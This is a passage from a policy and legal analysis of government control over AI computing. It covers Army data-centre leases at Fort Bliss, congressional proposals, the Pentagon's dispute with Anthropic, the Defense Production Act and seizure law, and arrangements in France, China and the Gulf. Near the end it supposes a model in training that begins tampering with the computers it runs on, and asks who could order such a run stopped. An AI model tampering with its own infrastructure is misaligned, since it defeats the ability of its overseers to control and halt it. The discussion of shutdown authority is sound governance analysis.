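On the public evidence, the Army has much less control at Fort Bliss than the army had at Camp Harrow. It owns the land and expects to get some of the computing power. It has not said that soldiers would guard the data halls or that any of the halls would be secret. The lease could add powers that nobody has announced, but the documents published so far give officers no role in choosing or approving an AI model.

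Carlyle does not develop frontier models, so a company that trains one at Fort Bliss would probably rent space or chips from Carlyle, or from a cloud provider that rents from Carlyle. The Army would have a contract with Carlyle but perhaps none with the engineers training the model. To know what they were training, the Army would need a right to that information in the lease, and Carlyle would have to put a matching term in every contract with its customers.

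Commercial customers help explain why the companies will pay for everything. They also raise again the problem of mixed sites under the law of armed conflict. Wallstreetcn reports that the Army's long-term aim is a campus combining commercial computing, sensitive military data and its own power supply. The Army has not said whether its share of the Fort Bliss site would have separate buildings and a separate power supply.

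The defence department may also want its own data centres. In May 2026 it asked for another $30 billion to build large ones, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). If the department paid for and owned a site, it could write the operator's instructions, which a landlord who takes part of the output usually cannot do.

### Guards and the power to stop work

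By law, a tenant on military land may build to ordinary commercial standards as long as the buildings have protection suited to their location and use. The Army chose the plot at Fort Bliss before it had worked out what that protection should be. Its representatives told Escobar in May that they had yet to complete the anti-terrorism and force protection assessments, which examine how an attacker might strike and how to stop an attack. The plot is next to the base's outer fence and close to homes. Escobar asked why a site that the department considers strategically important should be so exposed, and requested a classified briefing on the threats. The Army explained that a data centre deeper inside the base could interfere with training and testing.

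A base commander can ordinarily keep people out, and could probably halt construction by doing so. But, as at Camp Harrow, closing the gate would probably not stop a training run.

The Army secretary has the stronger legal power. If he keeps his right to revoke the lease, he can end the tenancy at any time. But revoking the lease is a poor way to stop a dangerous training run, because it would affect every customer on the site and would not give the Army the company's software, staff or model weights. To stop one run, a secretary would do better with a narrower right, written into the lease, to require an operator to suspend specific work. No such right has been made public for Fort Bliss.

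The Army protects its right to end leases more firmly in its November call. It will not negotiate the main terms, will not let a developer use the land as security for a loan, and will generally reject financing that restricts that right. Any change of ownership also needs the Army's approval. These terms do not apply to Fort Bliss, where Carlyle and the Army are negotiating their own.

The Army may also be able to interrupt computing at the nine bases through their electricity supply. Each power plant must be able to run separately from the grid and to cut off some users automatically when power is short. If the grid failed and the plant could not supply everyone, the data centre might have to slow down so that the base could keep running. But an officer could not lawfully cut the data centre's power for other reasons unless the lease allowed it. The president may have wider powers in an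 emergency, under laws that do not depend on who owns the land.

### What Congress has done

Congress had not enacted any limit aimed specifically at these data centres by late November 2026. The House of Representatives had come closest, passing a ban on certain foreign equipment in July as part of the annual defence policy bill. Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, had added the ban in the House Armed Services Committee. It would stop companies that lease military land from installing or operating data-centre equipment with certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors and other parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they were made, according to a Newsmax article that BenLurkin reposted as *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). Mother Jones describes it as a ban on Chinese-built components.

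The Army calls the ban an "unworkable standard" and says it would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. A senior Army official told reporters in June that American factories do not yet make some of the necessary parts (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push*, 2026). This could well be true of some parts, but the official spoke anonymously and the article does not list them. The Printed Circuit Board Association of America, however, says its members are ready to supply trusted boards (Floridian Press, *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*). Those members would gain from the ban, and circuit boards are only one of the items it covers.

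The security argument for the ban is reasonable. A compromised part could give an attacker a way into the site that no guard would notice, and RAND's highest security level calls for a very restricted choice of suppliers. The Army already accepts some of this argument. In its November call, it tells developers to avoid materials from "foreign entities of concern" and to exclude prohibited foreign companies entirely. But the Army set these terms itself and could relax them for a later project. Under a ban in law, it could make only the exceptions that Congress allowed.

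House and Senate negotiators were still working on a final defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. They could keep, change or drop the ban.

Representative John Garamendi of California proposed much closer supervision. Garamendi (2026), in *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, would have required the secretary of defense to certify several things to Congress before any new data-centre agreement:

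- how much of the computing would serve commercial customers, and under what limits;
- which military programmes would use the site;
- what security checks its workers would undergo; and
- where its hardware and software came from.

The secretary would also have sent Congress a yearly report on each site's military uses and security incidents, and on whether he was considering a clause that would let the department evict the tenant. The report would have included many of the facts missing from the Fort Bliss table. The committee rejected data-centre amendments in June (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). Garamendi's amendment was evidently not adopted, since Mother Jones reports that the Mills ban was the only limit on data centres in the committee's bill.

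Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to end the programme altogether. She drafted an amendment that would have made agencies close and remove AI data centres on federal land (Tlaib, 2026). Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee rejected a similar proposal from her, and she then introduced it as a separate bill. The same committee did add language to its defence spending bill that requires scrutiny of data centres proposed for bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). That measure is milder than Garamendi's or Tlaib's, and it too was only part of a bill.

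### The dispute over accountability

The Army says it needs far more computing than it has, and that private developers can supply it at no upfront cost to taxpayers. It chose Carlyle and CyrusOne through a competition, and the Corps of Engineers is to review the environmental effects before construction. At Fort Bliss, Army and Carlyle representatives met Escobar's staff and held a public listening session. Civilian officials run the programme under a president's order. By the usual standards of civilian control, there is little reason to object to who makes the decisions.

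Escobar objects to when the public gets to take part. She supports the base and credits the Army in her letter for the meetings, but she argues that they cannot replace real public input "if core project decisions have already been made". The Army had chosen the developer and the plot before outsiders could examine a detailed plan, and it intended to finish the environmental review within months. Residents also worry about water and electricity, and the utility told them that Fort Bliss's leaders would decide where the power came from.

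Her argument about the location is strong, because a review that begins after the Army has ruled out the rest of a huge base has few alternative sites left to compare. The review may still force the Army to publish a good deal about the buildings and their surroundings. It is much less likely to reveal who rents the chips or what they train on them, since environmental law deals with a project's physical effects.

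Building on military land can also put a project outside the authority of some local officials. The National Law Review article advises developers that bases may reduce their exposure to local land-use rules, and that some of the nine bases are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which may limit what state and local regulators can do. The article presents this as a possible commercial advantage, but it is a disadvantage for residents who want a local official to inspect the site. The Army would be both the landlord and one of the few authorities able to intervene.

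The Army would also be a customer, and the armed forces may defend a company they depend on when regulators try to supervise it. Mother Jones reports that Cameron Stanley, the defence department's chief AI officer, supported xAI in a dispute over permits by writing in a court filing that the "continued operation and availability" of its Grok model was a matter of "paramount national security". The filing does not concern a lease on a base, but an Army that came to rely on its share of Fort Bliss would have a similar reason to keep the site open, even if the lease gave the secretary the right to close it.

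## What legal powers let a government take over private AI computing?

The United States government has a range of legal powers over the companies that own AI data centres and models. The mildest is to refuse to buy from a company that will not accept the government's terms. The strongest is to seize a facility and pay for it, which the president can probably do only if Congress has authorised it. These powers apply to a company's own building in a city as well as to a campus at Fort Bliss. During 2026 officials used several of the milder powers against one company, Anthropic, and threatened to use a stronger one under the Defense Production Act.

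### Voluntary testing and contract terms

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which aims to give government officials access to new AI models for testing before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A clause in the order prevents agencies from using it to require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. But the clause does not cancel licensing powers that Congress has granted in other laws, and a president can revoke an executive order at any time.

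The NSA is part of the defence department, so a military agency tests civilian models even under this voluntary scheme. OpenAI supports federal testing but has suggested that a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could run it. The choice of agency would matter much more if Congress made the tests compulsory.

The government can also set conditions when it buys AI services. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every such contract. A company can refuse the clause and lose the sale, and if it accepts, it continues to own and run its computers. OpenAI says its contracts with the department still rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

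### Supply-chain-risk designation

Two laws allow the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from some military work by designating it a supply-chain risk. Differences between the laws later decided two lawsuits.

Congress passed what became section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies might plant faults in the defence department's computer systems. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier, but only from providing equipment for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. He must identify a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. He must also consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain his reasons to committees in Congress.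 He cannot use the section to bar the supplier from other agencies or to make defence contractors stop dealing with it altogether.

Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An exclusion under it could also extend to civilian agencies after a review, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The supplier has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026).

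A designation pushes a company away from the government, so it is almost the opposite of a takeover. It gives the secretary bargaining power, but not the company's chips or model weights. A company that fears losing its defence customers may accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an established defence supplier before the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The defence department had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These details come from the *Order on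 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the company's two lawsuits.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Hegseth saw this as an attempt to gain a veto over military operations.

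He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because, as Judge Lin observed, using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

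Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every company that does business with the US military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed formal designations under both laws on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary Emil Michael, who had just called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memo, emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

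Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit and everything else before Judge Lin. The table shows where the litigation stood in late November 2026.

| Step | Was it carried out? | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, 24 February | No | Nothing, since there was no order to review |
| Trump's order to all agencies, 27 February | Yes, at least eight civilian agencies ended their use of Anthropic's products | Lin ruled that it was unlawful retaliation for speech |
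| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, 27 February | Announced with immediate effect | Lin ruled it unlawful after the government conceded that it had no basis in statute |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Yes, until Lin suspended it on 26 March | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Yes, and it remains in force | The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

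The courts disagree less about what the two laws mean than their results suggest. Lin held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become a saboteur by arguing openly over a contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without any bad motive. For the majority, Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks was enough to meet that definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears in a list with sabotage.

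The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that they were reacting to a refused contract term, and pointed out that the department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety. Both motives may have been present. The refusal would explain an ordinary decision to stop buying, but not why Michael's memo, the main justification for the section 3252 designation, listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the risks.

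The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" affects many more companies than Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that officials could now designate a software provider merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. Almost every data-centre operator can do that, so the defence department may have considerable bargaining power over any company that sells it computing, even one whose machines have never failed.

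The designation already bars the department's other suppliers from using Claude to carry out covered contracts. According to the National Law Review article, it is unclear whether this includes tools such as accounting software that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic's products completely. Anthropic estimates that it could lose billions of dollars.

The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*)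 expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample.

Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is a longer list than the two restrictions Lin described.

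### Export controls

The Commerce Department can restrict what a company does with a model even if the company has never sold anything to the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. It usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also write to a single company, without first giving it a hearing, to say that a particular product now needs a licence. In April 2025, for example, the government told the chip maker Nvidia that it would need one to sell its H20 chips to China.

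The department used a letter with this sort of reach on 12 June 2026 to place two of Anthropic's models under control. The control lasted 18 days, until 30 June. Developers often replace their leading models within months, so even a brief restriction can use up a noticeable part of a model's commercial life.

The letter came ten days after Executive Order 14409, which contains a clause against mandatory licensing. The two are legally compatible because the clause limits what agencies may do under that order and does not change the export laws. The clause therefore gives developers less protection than it may appear to. The letter was also separate from the supply-chain dispute. Anthropic had filed both of its lawsuits in March, and the August and September rulings concerned the designations, so they do not settle whether the letter was lawful.

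A company would find an export control harder to challenge than a section 3252 designation. Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that law, so a company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Export controls apply only to exports, so the government cannot use them to make a company give its model to the army, and they generally leave the company free to serve American customers. But "export" includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. A control on model weights could therefore prevent some of a company's own engineers from doing their jobs.

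### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and must renew most of it periodically. The act gives the president two strong powers over companies, and presidents have largely delegated these powers to departments such as Commerce and Defense.

The government can use a priority rating to move its order to the front of the queue. A company that can fill a rated order must generally accept it and deliver it before unrated work, and wilful refusal is a crime. The defence department routinely rates its contracts for weapons and parts. The president can also use the allocation power to decide how materials, services and facilities are divided among users. Before using either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national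 defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. Allocation orders are much rarer than rated orders. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one in 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Rated orders and allocation orders give the government a claim on a data centre's capacity, but not day-to-day command of the facility. Suppose a company's data centre has 100,000 chips, all booked by customers, and the army places a rated order for 20,000 of them for three months. The company must normally make room, and the Act protects it from damages claims by the customers it delays. The army pays for the computing, and the company's engineers keep running the machines. Under an allocation order, the president might reserve half of the chips for defence work, but the company would still operate the data centre.

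Hegseth wanted to remove two terms from Anthropic's contract. He did not need priority over other customers, because the company was already willing to sell Claude to his department. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued both that its usage policy was one of its established terms and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold.

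Whether the second argument would have worked depends on whether the restrictions were in the contract or in the model itself. Judge Lin described the usage policy for military customers as purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see how the department used Claude. On that account, the department already had the product it wanted and objected only to the wording of a contract. The D.C. Circuit stressed restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. Removing those could require new training, and no provision of the Act clearly lets the president order a company to train a model. Because Hegseth never carried out the threat, no court has had to rule on the argument.

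The Act also lets the president demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and computing clusters, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At Camp Harrow, no officer had the right to know that a training run was under way. A similar reporting rule would have given the army that right without giving it any control over the work.

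### Seizure and the steel mills

The original Defense Production Act went further than priorities and allocations. It let the president requisition equipment and take over property, but Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953. A president who wanted to seize a data centre today would need another law or have to claim that the Constitution gave him the power directly.

President Truman made that claim in April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, steelworkers were about to strike, and he feared a shortage of steel for weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers and took instructions from the government. Truman could have tried to use the requisition powers, which were still in force, but his lawyers considered them too slow.

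The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's seizure. Being commander-in-chief did not entitle him to take private property at home to keep production going. In 1947, Congress had also considered a general power to seize plants during labour disputes, but did not grant it.

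Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president and Congress may share the power, and the outcome depends on the circumstances.
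- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president can rely only on powers that belong to him alone, and his claim is at its weakest.

Suppose the president orders the army to seize the city data centre and finish a training run there for a military model. If Congress had passed a law allowing him to take AI data centres in an emergency, he would be in Jackson's strongest position. The owner could still demand payment and argue that the president had not met the law's conditions, but would have little chance of proving that the president lacked the power altogether.

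Some existing laws might also authorise a takeover. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in the U.S. Code, lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If a company refuses to supply them, the president may take possession of its plant and run it. Congress wrote this for factories and mines, and it is far from clear that a trained model or three months of computing counts as an article or a material. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war. Using it to take over a training run would be a stretch, even though data centres contain many cables. If a court rejected these readings, the president could no longer claim authorisation from Congress and would fall into a weaker category of presidential power.

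Without any such law, the order would probably fall into Jackson's weakest category, where he put Truman's. Congress has laid down procedures for getting defence supplies from unwilling companies, and a president who seized a data centre would be bypassing them. The government could reply that letting a power expire in 1953 did not forbid its use on technology that did not exist then. That might persuade a court to treat Congress as silent on the question. The president would still need a convincing emergency and a reason why a priority order would not be enough.

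Courts may be more deferential now than *Youngstown* suggests. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Anthropic also cited *Youngstown* against Trump's order to the agencies, but even Judge Lin held that it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But these rulings concerned what the government buys. Seizing a company's property, which the Supreme Court stopped in 1952, is a much greater intrusion.

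A lawful seizure would also be expensive. When the government takes private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, usually fair market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably have to pay for model weights as well as buildings and chips. Taking a whole company would cost far more. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported value had passed $900 billion, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. Paying the owner would not secure the staff, because engineers who did not want to work for the army could resign.

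Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against him and the companies got them back. In the same time, an army holding a data centre could copy every model stored there and perhaps finish a training run already under way. A court could order the army to return the building and delete its copies, but it would have to rely largely on the army's word that it had deleted them.

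## How do other states arrange military access to AI computing?

France's armed forces ministry bought its own classified AI supercomputer. Chinese law lets the state take over civilian computing once it has mobilised for war. In the Gulf, where it owns neither the land nor many of the buildings, the United States relies largely on conditions attached to chip sales. None of these arrangements works like an American base lease.

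### France's classified supercomputer

France's machine, Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien in Suresnes, just west of Paris. The armed forces ministry gave the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American manufacturer, and Orange, a French telecoms company, and described Asgard as Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI (Ministère des Armées, 2024). The machine has no internet connection and is meant for the armed forces and defence companies. It opened in September 2025 (AASSDN, *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*), and by June 2026 the ministry was using it to train models on classified data (Ministère des Armées, *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*, 2026).

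The ministry appears to own Asgard outright. In January 2025, Bertrand Rondepierre, the director of the ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, spoke to a parliamentary committee of "the machine that we are currently buying" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

Neither AMIAD's founding rules nor Rondepierre's testimony to the committee identifies the team that runs Asgard from day to day. The rules, the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence* (2024), make the agency's engineers responsible for supplying and administering the computing it needs, but do not mention Asgard. Rondepierre said that AMIAD also works on infrastructure with DIRISI, the directorate responsible for the armed forces' networks.

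The ministry allows only French citizens cleared for national defence secrets to maintain the machine, but it has not announced an equivalent nationality rule for the people who use or operate it. In the Ministère des Armées' *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview given before the machine arrived, AMIAD's director said it would handle information at "secret" level, the lower of France's two classification levels since 2021. Most of AMIAD's staff are civilians. Rondepierre wanted military personnel to make up a tenth of the workforce, about 30 of 300 people, by the end of 2026. They would come from operational units for two or three years and then return, so that future commanders understood AI.

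Asgard gives the ministry limited independence. Rondepierre told deputies that retraining a large language model for defence in a reasonable time would occupy the whole machine. Training a series of frontier models would take far more computing power. AMIAD therefore works with Mistral AI, a French developer, and Rondepierre said he had no reason to use his own engineers when a company could deliver the right product on time and at the right price. If Mistral withdrew, the ministry would have to improve its models with its own much smaller team.

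France also depends on foreign hardware. Theatrum Belli's *Audition du ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2024) reprints an exchange from when the contract was still under negotiation, in which a deputy asked the minister whether choosing a largely American bid over one from the French company Atos would damage French sovereignty. An isolated network and French maintenance staff reduce what a foreign manufacturer could do to the machine after delivery, but they do not help France replace it, and Rondepierre expected it to be obsolete within a few years. If the United States refused an export licence for the next machine, France would have to find another supplier or keep using old chips.

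In June 2026 France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an "essential security interest", which lets France use exceptional purchasing procedures under European Union law. According to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), this could cut the time some purchases take from months to weeks. The ministry says it must control the dependencies it accepts, a more modest aim than having none. Faster purchasing also leaves outsiders less informed, because an open competition is one of the few occasions on which they learn what a defence ministry is buying.

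Officials have described Asgard's users in different ways. C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024) reports that in June 2024 the minister at the time, Sébastien Lecornu, said the ministry would share capacity with civilian applications, on the model of France's Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s. The announcement four months later mentioned only the armed forces and defence companies. Restricting Asgard to those users would keep civilian services out of a military target.

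### What China's mobilisation law lets the state take

France had to buy its computer, but the Chinese state could requisition one under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which applies when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. Requisition normally takes four steps.

1. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on general or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and immediate, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, may act first and report to the committee at the same time.
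2. A military unit that needs civilian resources submits a request. Requisition is available only if the state's stockpiles cannot meet the need in time.
3. A local government, at county level or above, carries out the requisition and gives the owner a receipt. It can force an unwilling company to comply and can fine it.
4. After use, the government returns the property. It pays compensation for direct economic losses and for anything lost or damaged beyond repair.

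The law defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials used for production, services or daily life. It exempts homes, household necessities and the essential supplies of institutions such as orphanages. A data centre's buildings and chips clearly fall within the definition. It is less clear whether model weights do, because the Chinese word for "materials" ordinarily refers to physical goods. An army that held the servers would have the weights in practice, even if the definition did not cover them.

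After mobilisation, China may also impose controls on whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. It can require most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "defence service", which includes supporting military operations. A Chinese engineer would therefore have much less freedom than an American one to refuse to work for the army.

Suppose Camp Harrow were in a Chinese province and the company owned all ten halls. Before mobilisation, this law would not let the army take the nine commercial halls for ordinary operations, although separate rules cover requisition for exercises and training. After mobilisation, the army could ask the provincial government for all ten, regardless of how many it had reserved by contract. This is the main difference from a dedicated share at Fort Bliss.

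The mobilisation law sets out what the state may do in a crisis, but it doesn't show what the army does now. The best-documented overlap between military and civilian computing in China predates the current AI boom. It is undisputed that the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, and that the machine went into service at a civilian national centre in Guangzhou. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the university and to three national supercomputing centres, saying it believed that Tianhe machines were being used in work on nuclear explosives. It restricted seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2021, saying that they supported military modernisation. These accusations came from a rival government that did not publish the intelligence behind them.

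An army that uses a company's model may not be using the company's computers. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, publishes the weights of its main models, so any army with enough chips can run them without DeepSeek's help.

### Party command of the army

The Chinese armed forces answer to the Communist Party. The party's constitution gives the party "absolute leadership" over them, and the National Defence Law also places them under party leadership. The state constitution assigns command to a state Central Military Commission whose chairman is responsible to the National People's Congress, but the party has a commission of the same name with essentially the same members. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and the country's president, chairs both.

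China has civilian control on the narrowest definition, because Xi is not a career officer and no general has a recognised right to overrule his orders. But civilian authority in Feaver and Kohn's sense comes from voters, and Chinese voters cannot remove the party. Party doctrine rejects the "nationalisation" of the army, which would make the army serve the state under whichever party governed.

This is close to what Huntington called subjective control. Political officers serve alongside commanders, and party committees inside military units take part in major decisions. If the army requisitioned a data centre, the party would lead the local officials who organised the requisition, the officers who used the chips and the judges who heard any complaint. The civilian government and the army would divide the work, but both would be under the same leadership at the top.

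### American computing in the Gulf

President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Ownership varies by site. Amazon owned and ran the data centres that Iran struck in March 2026. The Emirati company G42 is the builder of the planned Abu Dhabi campus, and US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres there.

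Private guards normally protect the buildings, and the host state handles policing and air defence outside them. American troops stationed nearby are there by agreement with its government, and being close to a data centre gives them no authority over it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that the United States may be unable to control the physical danger to such sites and that no agreement with the host can guarantee their safety. It also suggests that Washington might be drawn into new commitments to defend them.

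The United States attaches its security terms mostly to exports. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a Commerce Department licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and the department can attach conditions to each licence. In November 2025 it approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided both met security and reporting requirements. The UAE had also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

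Such conditions are better suited to tracking chips than to governing how they are used. An inspector can count processors and compare the total with the licence, which is useful because, as Brookings points out, ordinary data-centre chips are small enough to smuggle. But to find out whether a customer is training a dangerous model, the inspector would need the operator's records and probably the customer's too.

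The host state's officials can enter a data centre under their own law, but American officials need consent. A data centre export scheme created by the Commerce Department in 2024 therefore required operators to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A company that broke this agreement could lose its supply of chips, but US inspectors could not enter a site in Abu Dhabi by force. Brookings adds that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, so the state that set the security terms may not have the easiest access.

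A government can agree to give up its usual right to enter a data centre on its territory. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 treaty that gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. A 2025 Saudi draft law would similarly let foreign states have data centres in the kingdom governed by those states' own laws. But the Estonian archive is small and poses no threat, and a host might be less willing to give up access to a huge campus that it had helped to pay for.

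It may be easier to choose what runs abroad. Brookings notes that answering users' requests works better close to those users, while training depends much less on location. A company could therefore serve Gulf customers from the Gulf and train its frontier models at home. The finished weights could still be stolen, but a host government could not interrupt the training. Brookings has not yet worked out which uses are safe in which countries. Its project receives money from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres around the world.

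### Who could order a training run to stop?

If a model in training at Mont-Valérien began to tamper with the computers it runs on, AMIAD's director would have authority over his own staff, but the rules do not specify whose order would stop a job that a defence company or another part of the armed forces was running on Asgard. The director answers to the armed forces minister through a committee that the minister chairs and the ministry's inspectorate may attend. The National Assembly can bring down the minister's government, and its defence committee can question both the minister and the director. At the 2025 hearing, Rondepierre several times withheld details because the session was public, though he offered to provide more elsewhere.

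At a Chinese company's data centre in peacetime, the managers can stop the run, and they answer to the company's owners and to regulators. Once the army has requisitioned the site, an order to stop it would have to come through the army's chain of command, which leads to Xi as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The mobilisation law gives the owner a receipt and a claim for compensation, but no say in how the army uses the machines. The owner could in principle sue the local government over the requisition or the amount paid, but Chinese courts cannot hear challenges to acts of state in national defence. The party does punish officers, and in October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, over alleged corruption.

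In Abu Dhabi, the American company operating the machines could stop the run remotely. The US government could put legal pressure on that company or withhold future chips, and its officials would answer to the president and Congress for either step. The Emirati government could order a stop under its own law or insist that the work continue. An order either way might come from Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and the chairman of G42, which built the campus. No elected body could overrule him. The Federal National Council, half of whose members are appointed, can question ministers but only advises on legislation.

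## What does the history of nuclear control show about civilian and military custody?

In 1946 the US Congress transferred atomic weapons from the Army to a civilian commission. By 1967 the armed forces again had custody of every finished weapon. But a civilian department still designs and builds the weapons, and officers may not use one without the president's authority. People who argue about state control of AI cite this precedent more often than any other, and both sides can find support in it.

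### The Army's bomb project

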